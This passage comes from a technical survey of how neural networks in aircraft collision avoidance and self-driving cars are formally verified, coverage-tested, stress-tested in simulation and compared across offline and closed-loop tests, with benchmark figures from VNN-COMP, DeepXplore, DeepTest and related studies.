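| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

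The counterexample was an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the original table. This was a real fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network, but simulations had already revealed the discrepancy. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Verification therefore found no new faults in this trial, but it did provide proofs. The 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

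Larger input sets take longer to check. For one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

Verifiers have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools each solved all 186 combinations of network and property in the competition's version of ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The 186 include the five on which Reluplex had timed out. Developers could therefore recheck all 45 networks within six hours of retraining them.

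### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020, running them on rented computers of equal cost. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN came first among seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. It won again in 2026, against 12 others. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Each instance consists of one network, one property to check and a time limit. Almost a third of the regular instances involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). Without these, the share solved falls to 91 per cent.

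| Benchmark | Parameters | Time per instance | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Up to 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

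The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves little to check. The transformers have under a thousandth as many parameters but contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but this benchmark contains almost no false properties that would expose a faulty tool. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for wrong or unsupported answers.

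These percentages also depend on how the organisers and participants chose the instances. For the photograph benchmark, they left out images that a simple method could verify, which makes the remaining set harder. In other cases they made the networks easier to verify. The transformers have only two or three layers, and for an object detection benchmark the designers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images.

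Training a network so that it is easy to verify can reduce its accuracy. One benchmark uses classifiers trained in this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. When each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one network classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly and had proofs of stability for 66 per cent. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57 per cent correctly and had proofs of stability for 35 per cent.

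Driving networks can be far larger than any of these. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that the chipmaker NVIDIA released to researchers in 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, more than 70 times as many as VGG-16, although NVIDIA intends developers to derive smaller models from it for use in cars. Camera images are also an obstacle because a two-megapixel image has about 740 times as many pixels as the input to the competition's object detector. On the benchmark with the largest input, 1.2 million values, verifiers found six counterexamples but no proofs. They did settle all 50 instances of a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, so they are closer to handling small control networks than a complete camera-based driving system.

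### Properties that nobody wrote down

The main objection to verification is that it checks only the properties someone has stated. Even an engineer who thought of cyclists on bridges with traffic below would struggle to define the set of all camera images that show such a scene.

The objection is weaker when the inputs are a few measured quantities. The proof that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead and approaching covers every combination of speed, distance and angle within the stated ranges. If an odd combination triggered the wrong advice, the verifier would find it even if nobody had suspected it. Verification can therefore reveal unexpected triggers if somebody has described the wrong output and included the trigger in X.

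Engineers can also state properties broad enough to cover many faults. Monotonicity, for example, might require that braking never weakens as an obstacle gets closer, whatever the other inputs are. A violation could reveal a fault that nobody had imagined. But a new benchmark of monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu produced counterexamples in all 50 instances, and engineers would still have to determine which of them matter in flight. Monotonicity also needs inputs with a meaningful order, such as distance, and it is much harder to say which way a pixel should change when a cyclist comes closer.

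Local stability, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes slightly, is easier to state for images. Only three tools solved any of the traffic sign instances, and they did so by finding counterexamples, never by proving stability. A camera might never produce the exact changes in those counterexamples. Proofs of local stability also cover only very small changes, such as camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre in a benchmark for indoor robots. A network that consistently fails to detect the cyclist on the bridge is stable around that image, so proving stability would not reveal the fault.

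Developers can also prove more about a smaller component. Verifiers can check some control networks with two to six inputs across their whole operating range, and a developer could use such a network, or conventional software, to trigger emergency braking. The proof might guarantee braking whenever the measured distance falls below a safe limit. That guarantee would hold whatever mistakes the main driving network made, as long as the distance measurement came from a separate source. If both systems relied on the same camera network and it missed a cyclist, the emergency system would get no distance to the cyclist and would not brake.

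A run-time monitor can detect inputs that a proof doesn't cover. If the proof covers a range of speeds and distances, a few lines of ordinary code can check whether the current readings lie inside it and switch to a fallback if they don't. This is far less useful for images, because proofs cover only tiny neighbourhoods around stored pictures, and nearly every new camera frame would fall outside them. A monitor can instead check for dangerous behaviour, such as a car keeping its speed while a laser scanner detects an object ahead. This could catch failures with causes nobody foresaw, but someone still has to define the dangerous behaviour.

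### From the proved model to the car

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the network, and the computer in the vehicle may behave slightly differently. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them after each operation. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

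Rounding also affects counterexamples. The organisers of VNN-COMP found in 2025 that some inputs violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. In 2026 they required every counterexample to lie exactly within X and ran them all with the same software version. Inputs very close to the limit can still give different results elsewhere. Developers can reduce this risk by proving a property with a margin, for example that braking exceeds the required strength by 1 per cent, if they know that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. If they compress the network to fit the car's computer, they also need to verify the compressed version.

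Verification tools can contain bugs too. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors, although two researchers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

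Inaccurate sensors create a larger gap. If the radar reports 60 metres when the obstacle is 40 metres away, a verified network will give the correct response for 60 metres. For cameras, researchers have tried to describe realistic variation by attaching an image generator to the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances, but the proofs cover only images the generator can produce.

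Correct outputs at each moment do not guarantee that a vehicle will travel safely. Sasaki (2026) distinguishes VNN-COMP's checks on a network alone from closed-loop verification, which also models how the vehicle moves in response and what the network receives next. In their 2017 ACAS Xu proofs, Katz and colleagues checked only the network, leaving open whether an aircraft that followed the verified advice would avoid a collision.

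## Tests generated from a network's internals

Formal verification struggles with large neural networks that process camera images, but a computer can run such a network on one image and calculate its gradients in a fraction of a second. From 2017 onwards, researchers used this speed to generate test images from the networks' internals. They hoped that gradients would steer the search towards failures, and that activations would show how thoroughly the tests had exercised the network and therefore when to stop testing.

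### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same lines. When Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, code coverage was 100 per cent every time. They proposed neuron coverage instead, "neuron" being another word for a unit. It is the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

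coverage = units that exceed t for at least one input / all units.

Suppose a toy braking network again receives a camera reading x₁ and a radar reading x₂ between 0 and 1, and has four hidden units:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

C = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

D = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

A tester tries three inputs with a threshold of 0.5.

| Test input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D | Coverage so far |
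|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors indicate an obstacle (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 25% |
| Neither does (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Only the camera does (0.8, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 75% |

Unit B exceeds 0.5 only when the radar strongly indicates an obstacle that the camera barely registers. The input (0.1, 0.9) would raise coverage to 100 per cent. The measure is appealing because trying to raise coverage can lead testers to cases like this one, which are worth testing.

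But coverage does not take the network's output into account, so a network that brakes wrongly for all four inputs would still have 100 per cent coverage. Coverage also depends on the threshold. With t = 0, the first two inputs are enough for full coverage, while with t = 0.75 all three inputs in the table give zero coverage. Pei and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments, and in some they first rescaled the activations within each layer.

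### DeepXplore: disagreement as the oracle

DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, needs several networks trained for the same task. It uses differential testing, an older software-testing technique that treats disagreement between programs given the same input as a sign of error. If two networks steer left and a third steers right for the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong, and testers can detect this without labelling the image.

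The search starts from an image that all the networks place in the same class, c. With three networks, the tool picks one at random, say F₁, and a unit that no test has yet activated. It then changes the image x so as to increase

F₂(x) + F₃(x) − λ₁F₁(x) + λ₂a(x).

Each F(x) is a network's score for class c, and a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit. The formula's value rises when F₂ and F₃ give the original class a higher score, F₁ gives it a lower one and the unit becomes more active. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of these aims. The tool holds the networks' weights fixed and calculates the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels, whereas training holds the images fixed and calculates a gradient with respect to the weights. The tool moves the pixels a small step along the gradient and repeats this until the networks disagree. It then saves the image,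 records which units the image activated and goes on to the next starting image.

Unrestricted changes could create images that a camera would never produce. DeepXplore therefore allows only certain changes, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding black specks that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case, a steering network based on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

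The team tested three networks for each of five tasks, with 2,000 starting inputs per network. The times below are averages over ten runs on a laptop, using the fastest of five step sizes.

| Task | Disagreements found per network | Time to the first disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827–1,968 | 0.19 seconds |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969–1,996 | 1.06 seconds |
| Steering from camera images (Udacity) | 1,720–1,930 | 0.50 seconds |
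| Detecting malicious PDF files | 789–1,253 | 0.16 seconds |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 | 7.65 seconds |

These are counts of failures, and far fewer faults could be causing them. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause.

It is also unclear how much the gradient contributed to the image results. The counts for digits, photographs and steering come from brightness changes alone. The tool changes every pixel by the same amount, so the gradient determines only whether to brighten or darken the image. A tester without access to the weights could try brightening and darkening the image by various amounts. The gradient determines much more for Android apps, where the tool uses it to choose which of 545,333 possible features to add.

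Differential testing misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train networks independently. But their three steering networks were variants of one design, trained on the same data, and none would have learned about a cyclist on a bridge if the data contained no such scene. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even separately written programs often failed on the same inputs.

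DeepXplore can fail to find disagreements between very similar networks. In one experiment, it compared a digit classifier with versions of itself trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by one image, it found none in 1,000 steps. Comparing a new release with the previous one may therefore reveal little if their training data is nearly the same.

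### DeepTest: steering in artificial rain and fog

DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network. Its oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. A tester may not know the ideal steering angle for an image, but can expect it to stay about the same when rain starts to fall.

DeepTest tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Each network calculates a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest altered the images' brightness and contrast, blurred, shifted, enlarged, sheared and slightly rotated them, and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters. It also used a coverage-guided search that applied two random changes at a time, kept the new image if it activated new units, and then tried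 the same changes again.

A rule that the angle must stay identical would flag harmless differences. Tian and colleagues therefore compared the angle for the altered image with the human driver's angle for the original, and reported an error only if

(human angle − network's angle)² > λ × the network's mean squared error on the original images.

The paper uses λ = 5 for its main results and scales angles so that 1 stands for the maximum of 25 degrees. If the networks' published errors are on that scale, the rule allows deviations of up to roughly 12 to 18 degrees.

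| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Combinations from the guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Only the guided search, which found 820 of the errors, used the network's internals to choose images. The other 87 per cent came from fixed image changes and a rule about outputs, so a black-box tester could have found them. Tian and colleagues compared the coverage achieved by the guided search and by unguided changes, but not how many errors each found in the same number of images. It is therefore unknown how much coverage helped in finding the 820 errors.

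### How many of these errors would matter on the road

The number of errors DeepTest reports depends heavily on the tolerance, falling from 39,690 with λ = 1 to 3,464 with λ = 10. Rambo's errors in fog make up 65 per cent of the main total and could all have the same cause, so neither figure is a count of separate faults. When the team retrained Epoch with artificial rain and fog, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. This suggests that a single repair can remove many of these failures.

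Tian and colleagues also filtered out changes that might alter the correct steering angle, such as a 30-degree rotation. They kept a simple change only if the network's mean squared error on the altered images stayed within 0.03 of its error on the originals. This reduces false reports but can hide serious faults. If a network steered badly on almost every blurred image, its average error would rise and the filter would discard blurring. The team did not apply the filter to rain, fog or the guided search.

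All four researchers looked through the reported errors and agreed that 130 were false, about 2 per cent of the total. The share was 8 per cent for simple changes and less than 1 per cent for fog. They describe this review as subjective, and it covered only whether the steering angle looked unsafe for a single picture. A car receives many images per second, so the network may correct one wrong angle at the next image, while an error that persists through a foggy bend could take the car off the road. Testers have to run the whole car, for example in a simulator, to tell these cases apart. The three networks also did not control the brakes or the accelerator. DeepTest showed that competition networks steered badly in artificial weather, but did not estimate how many of the errors would have led to a crash.

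### Whether raising coverage finds more faults

DeepXplore's results had already given reason to doubt the value of its coverage term. In three trials on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues found 2,394 disagreements in total without the term and 2,114 with it. They thought the loss worthwhile because the images were more diverse, with an average distance from the starting image about 19 per cent greater. But that distance measures how much the pixels changed, and a larger change can still expose the same fault.

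Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard attacks, which use gradients to find small pixel changes that make a network fail, and added a term that rewards more even activations within a layer, which usually raises coverage. By varying the term's weight, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, including two steering networks based on DAVE-2. They used four thresholds and calculated the correlation between coverage and the attack's success rate for every combination of network, attack and threshold.

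Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, no correlation exceeded 0.30. The average success rate fell from 65 per cent without the extra term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, as measured by two automatic realism scores. Of the 64 correlations with these scores, 44 were in that direction and only one was strong in the opposite direction.

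Some of the fall in success is to be expected, because a search that must also raise coverage has less freedom to find successful attacks. The experiment also counts a successful attack as a defect, although a camera may never record such precise pixel changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only that coverage is a poor target for generating tests, not that it is useless.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on images from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool. According to a summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the networks' quality did not. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage may have been found because the search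 was designed to fool the network. Small changes that fool a network exist almost everywhere, so such a search will find failures whether or not it raises coverage.

### Finer coverage, surprise and uncertainty

One response was to measure activations in more detail. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) covers six measures and provides a tool that calculates all six. K-multisection coverage divides each unit's range during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. If every unit in the toy network ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k were 4, there would be 16 sections, and the three inputs in the table would reach 7 of them, or 44 per cent. Boundary coverage counts activations outside the range seen in training.

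Finer measures are harder to max out, but they still weight every unit equally. In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) focus on the units that contribute most to changes in the network's error when the input changes slightly. In their own tests of their tool, they report finding about 1.2 times as many errors from small input changes as earlier tools, and about five times as many errors caused by corrupted training data.

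Surprise adequacy measures how far an input is from the training data by comparing the activations they produce. One version estimates how common similar activations were in training. The distance-based version finds the training example of the same class with the most similar activations. It then divides the input's distance from that example by the example's distance from the nearest training example of another class. If a picture labelled "cyclist" is 6 units from the nearest training cyclist, and that cyclist is 4 units from the nearest lamp post, the picture's surprise is 6/4 = 1.5. A picture 2 units from the same cyclist would score 2/4 = 0.5.

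Uncertainty methods use only the output probabilities, so a tester needs no access to weights or activations. DeepGini, for example, calculates 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A network that gives "cyclist" and "lamp post" 50 per cent each scores 0.5, while one that gives "cyclist" 99 per cent scores about 0.02. DeepGini misses confident mistakes, such as a cyclist whom the network labels a lamp post with 99 per cent probability.

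### Selecting images at equal budget

Recent studies mostly use these scores to select tests from a large pool of unlabelled images. Labelling costs money, so they compare methods by what each finds with the same number of labels. Random selection finds few failures if the network is accurate. For example, one digit classifier in a 2026 comparison misclassifies 132 of 10,000 test images, so a random sample of 200 contains fewer than three of these mistakes on average.

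That comparison, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), is among the broadest so far. It covers 15 methods, including random selection, and 13 networks for digits, steering, film reviews and Android apps. It tests them on ordinary data and on data with corruption, attacks or other shifts, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels. Among the methods that were best at finding faults, there was a clear trade-off between performance and speed. For estimating a network's accuracy, Zhang and colleagues recommend methods that pick a varied set of inputs, which did better than methods designed to estimate accuracy.

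Zhang and colleagues also tried to count faults separately from failures. They grouped similar mistakes into clusters and checked whether each cluster behaved like one fault. For steering, they retrained a network on 85 per cent of a cluster. Accuracy rose by an average of 87 percentage points for the rest of that cluster but by 19 points for the other clusters. This supports treating the clusters as different faults, although they checked only three clusters per dataset.

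Zhang and colleagues could not apply distance-based surprise, DeepGini or entropy, another measure of uncertainty, to the Udacity steering networks. All three methods need class probabilities, which a network that outputs an angle does not provide. The methods could still help to test a classifier that distinguishes cyclists from lamp posts.

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that DeepGini is more efficient than random or coverage-based selection. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) introduces DuFP, which generally found more faults than coverage, surprise or uncertainty methods at the same budget, though this is again a comparison by the method's own developers.

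Selection methods can find only failures already in the pool of images. If the pool has no picture of a cyclist on a bridge with traffic below, ranking images by surprise or uncertainty will not find that case. The advantage of these methods over road testing is that they reduce the labelling needed after a fleet has collected millions of images.

### Steering the search and deciding when to stop

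There is fairly good evidence for using gradients to steer the search. Yan and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack was more effective than DeepHunter's coverage-guided search. Gradients help most when a tester can change thousands of features, as with the Android apps, and least when the tester can change only brightness.

It is less certain how much gradients improve on random changes. Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore with random selection on coverage and on how much retraining helped, but not on how many disagreements each found in the same time. Adding 100 DeepXplore images to the digit training set improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding random or adversarial images. Gradient searches also make only limited changes to existing images, so they can show that darkening an image of a bridge causes a failure, but will not turn an empty road into a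 bridge with a cyclist on it.

Coverage has much weaker support as a stopping rule. From 12 starting images, DeepXplore reached 100 per cent coverage of each steering network, excluding the fully connected layers, in about 12 seconds or less. A tester who stopped there would have missed nearly all of the more than 1,700 disagreements per network that DeepXplore found from 2,000 starting images. Many of those may share a cause, but a tester cannot tell from full coverage how many causes remain. The work of measuring coverage also has to be repeated after each retraining, as Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*.

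A random sample gives testers a better way to decide when to stop testing, and it requires no access to the network's internals. If a network labels 200 randomly chosen images correctly, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1.5 per cent on images from the same source. Two hundred images chosen by gradient or surprise would probably expose more failures, but they would not support that claim.

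## Searching for failures in simulation

A driving simulator can show whether wrong steering angles like those DeepTest found would make a car leave the road, because it runs the driving system in a closed loop. Several times a second, it calculates what the car's sensors would register, passes this to the driving system and moves the car as the system commands. Testers also control the other road users, the weather and the sensor errors, so they can search for conditions that cause failures instead of waiting for them to occur.

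### Adaptive stress testing

It is easy to cause a crash in a simulator. If an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, no driving system can avoid it, and the crash reveals nothing about the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Let x be the disturbances at one time step, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace, and let p(x | s) be their probability in situation s. Among all sequences that end in a failure, the method looks for the one with the highest value of

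p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, acts as the adversary and chooses the disturbances, treating the system under test as a black box. At each step it receives the logarithm of p(x | s), which is lower for less probable disturbances. At the end of the run it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable failure earns the highest total reward. The distance penalty helps the program learn from runs without a crash, because missing a pedestrian by one metre brings a smaller penalty than missing by five.

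Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the movements of one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The car used a simple formula that made it stop for people in the road but ignore anyone still on the pavement. In one scenario, with almost no intervention from the adversary, a pedestrian who kept walking at a normal pace stepped into the road too late for the car to stop. This was a real fault, which could be fixed by making the car also account for people on the pavement. Koren and colleagues already knew that the formula was unsafe, so they demonstrated the method but discovered nothing unexpected.

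In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car and was to blame for the collision, so the designers had nothing to fix. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame. Specifying the oracle is therefore difficult here too, even though a simulator can detect every collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures.

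Koren and colleagues also compared two search programs. One used a neural network and needed about a million simulator steps or fewer per scenario. The other built a tree of possible sequences and needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion steps, counted over 100 runs. They state that the neural network always needed less than 1 per cent as many steps, but their figures support this only for the two scenarios in which the pedestrian was to blame. In the scenario where the car was at fault, the neural network needed 43 per cent as many.

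### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In one of them, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft dropped below the other before the pilot responded, so the climb brought them back together. Ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

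With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem. Most of the two-aircraft near-collisions involved manoeuvres that pilots would hardly ever make. The search may also have missed near-collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

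The method can also compare two versions of a system by running them side by side and rewarding failures that occur in only one. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found such cases in 10 encounters, while the reverse search found failures unique to TCAS in 22. Developers could use this technique to look for faults that a new release has introduced. Neither this version of ACAS X nor Koren's simulated car was a neural network. A black-box search works the same way on a network, but these results do not show how many faults it would find.

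### Recovering the true failure rate

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate how often they happen. Importance sampling can do this, even when the testers deliberately make the scenes dangerous. They multiply each crash by a correction factor, which is the probability of the scene in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. With n tests, the estimated crash rate is

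(sum of the correction factors of all crashes) / n.

Suppose one in 10,000 encounters in ordinary traffic is a sharp cut-in, where another car suddenly moves in ahead, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of these cut-ins. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 encounters. A tester runs 1,000 simulated encounters and makes half of them sharp cut-ins. About 50 of these 500 end in a crash, which is 5 per cent of all tests. Each crash has a correction factor of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. A thousand ordinary encounters would have had only a 1 per cent chance of producing any crash.

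The method is less reliable for failures that the tester did not anticipate. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million of the other encounters. The 500 tests of this kind will almost certainly produce no such crash, in which case the estimate will omit this risk. If one does occur, its correction factor is about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly 0.002, nearly 200 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but any one of them can be far off. If the tester leaves out a kind of scene in which the car can crash, even the average will be too low.

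The tester also needs to know how common each scene is in real traffic. If sharp cut-ins are twice as common as assumed, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Choosing the dangerous scenes by hand becomes impractical when dozens of vehicles can each accelerate, brake or change lanes every tenth of a second. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes how a neural network can learn to choose these scenes. The simulated traffic mostly follows patterns from recorded human driving, but at selected moments the network sets the probability that one vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. For each crash during training, the network receives a penalty that rises with the crash's correction factor. This teaches it to cause the crashes that are most probable in ordinary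 traffic most often.

A related task is to train a network to cause as many crashes as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because almost every moment of driving is harmless and provides no useful training signal. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the harmless moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of the time steps, from the training data and joined up the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes. They call the method "dense" because the remaining data contain far more information about danger.

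The testers measured the acceleration by counting how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. In ordinary traffic, this takes about 30 crashes, since (1.645 / 0.3)² is about 30. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million 400-metre tests, so they would need about 190 million tests.

| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained adversary | Acceleration |
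|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The often-quoted acceleration of a thousand to a hundred thousand times combines results from two kinds of test. In pure simulation, the acceleration was about one to two thousand times. The much higher figures come from a real Lincoln car on a test track, surrounded by virtual vehicles. No real car could have driven the 25 million tests used for comparison. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the track tests provide little evidence about whether the car's cameras would have detected real ones.

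The acceleration figures also leave out the simulation needed to train the adversary. Developers can spread that effort over several systems, because the trained adversary worked on a second simulated car without retraining and again made testing about a thousand times faster than with ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues checked accuracy by comparing the corrected crash rate with the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, and the two agreed. The corrected rate came from about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million tests, but the ordinary rate came from only about 37 crashes in 234 million. Those 37 crashes are enough to check the overall rate to within roughly 30 per cent, but too few to compare rare crash types closely. More importantly, both rates came from the same simulator, so although the method reproduces the simulator's crash rate much faster, the agreement does not show that real roads have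 the same rate. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather for later work.

### Testing on recorded images and in a closed loop

Simulation takes more computing than running a network on stored images, so developers would save time if the stored images revealed the same failures. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three steering networks from the Udacity competition. The researchers used PreScan, a commercial simulator, to generate 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. In the offline test, they gave each network a fixed sequence of images and compared its steering angles with the correct ones. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car, so each mistake changed the next image.

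Haq and colleagues counted an offline result as unacceptable if the average error was at least 2.5 degrees, and an online result as unacceptable if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. They chose these limits to match, because a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour with a steady error of 2.5 degrees drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

| Network | Both acceptable | Only online unacceptable | Only offline unacceptable | Both unacceptable | Disagreement |
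|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 unsafe runs, or two thirds. The online test missed only two of the 76 cases that the offline test had flagged, and in both the road was too short for the car to drift past the limit. Small errors add up in a closed loop. In one scenario, the offline error stayed below 1 degree for every image, but the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

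The speed used in the calculation matters because a faster car drifts a metre sooner. The test would miss fewer unsafe runs with a stricter offline limit, though Haq and colleagues say that many disagreements would remain. The networks also drove unsafely in at least 80 per cent of the online scenarios, so the share of missed failures could be quite different for a commercial system. Small errors can accumulate in any system that steers in a closed loop, although a system that corrects its position well may stop them from growing.

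Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions in which developers could rely on the offline test alone. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when offline and online tests would agree was right only 71 per cent of the time. Developers can still use offline tests to reject a bad network quickly, because nearly every large offline error also led to unsafe driving online.

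### The gap between simulation and reality

The main objection to simulation is that a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. They may leave out something that matters in the real world or represent it inaccurately, which can hide real failures or create false ones. For example, pilots in Lee and colleagues' aircraft simulator received no early warning of nearby traffic, although the real system gives one, so some sudden manoeuvres looked more likely than they are.

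Haq and colleagues measured one part of this gap, the difference between simulated and real images. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of a real Udacity recording that had similar steering angles, and compared each network's average error on the simulated and real drives.

| Network | Average difference in error | Pairs that differed by no more than 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7 degrees | 96% |
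| Chauffeur | 2.0 degrees | 66% |
| Komanda | 0.6 degrees | 97% |

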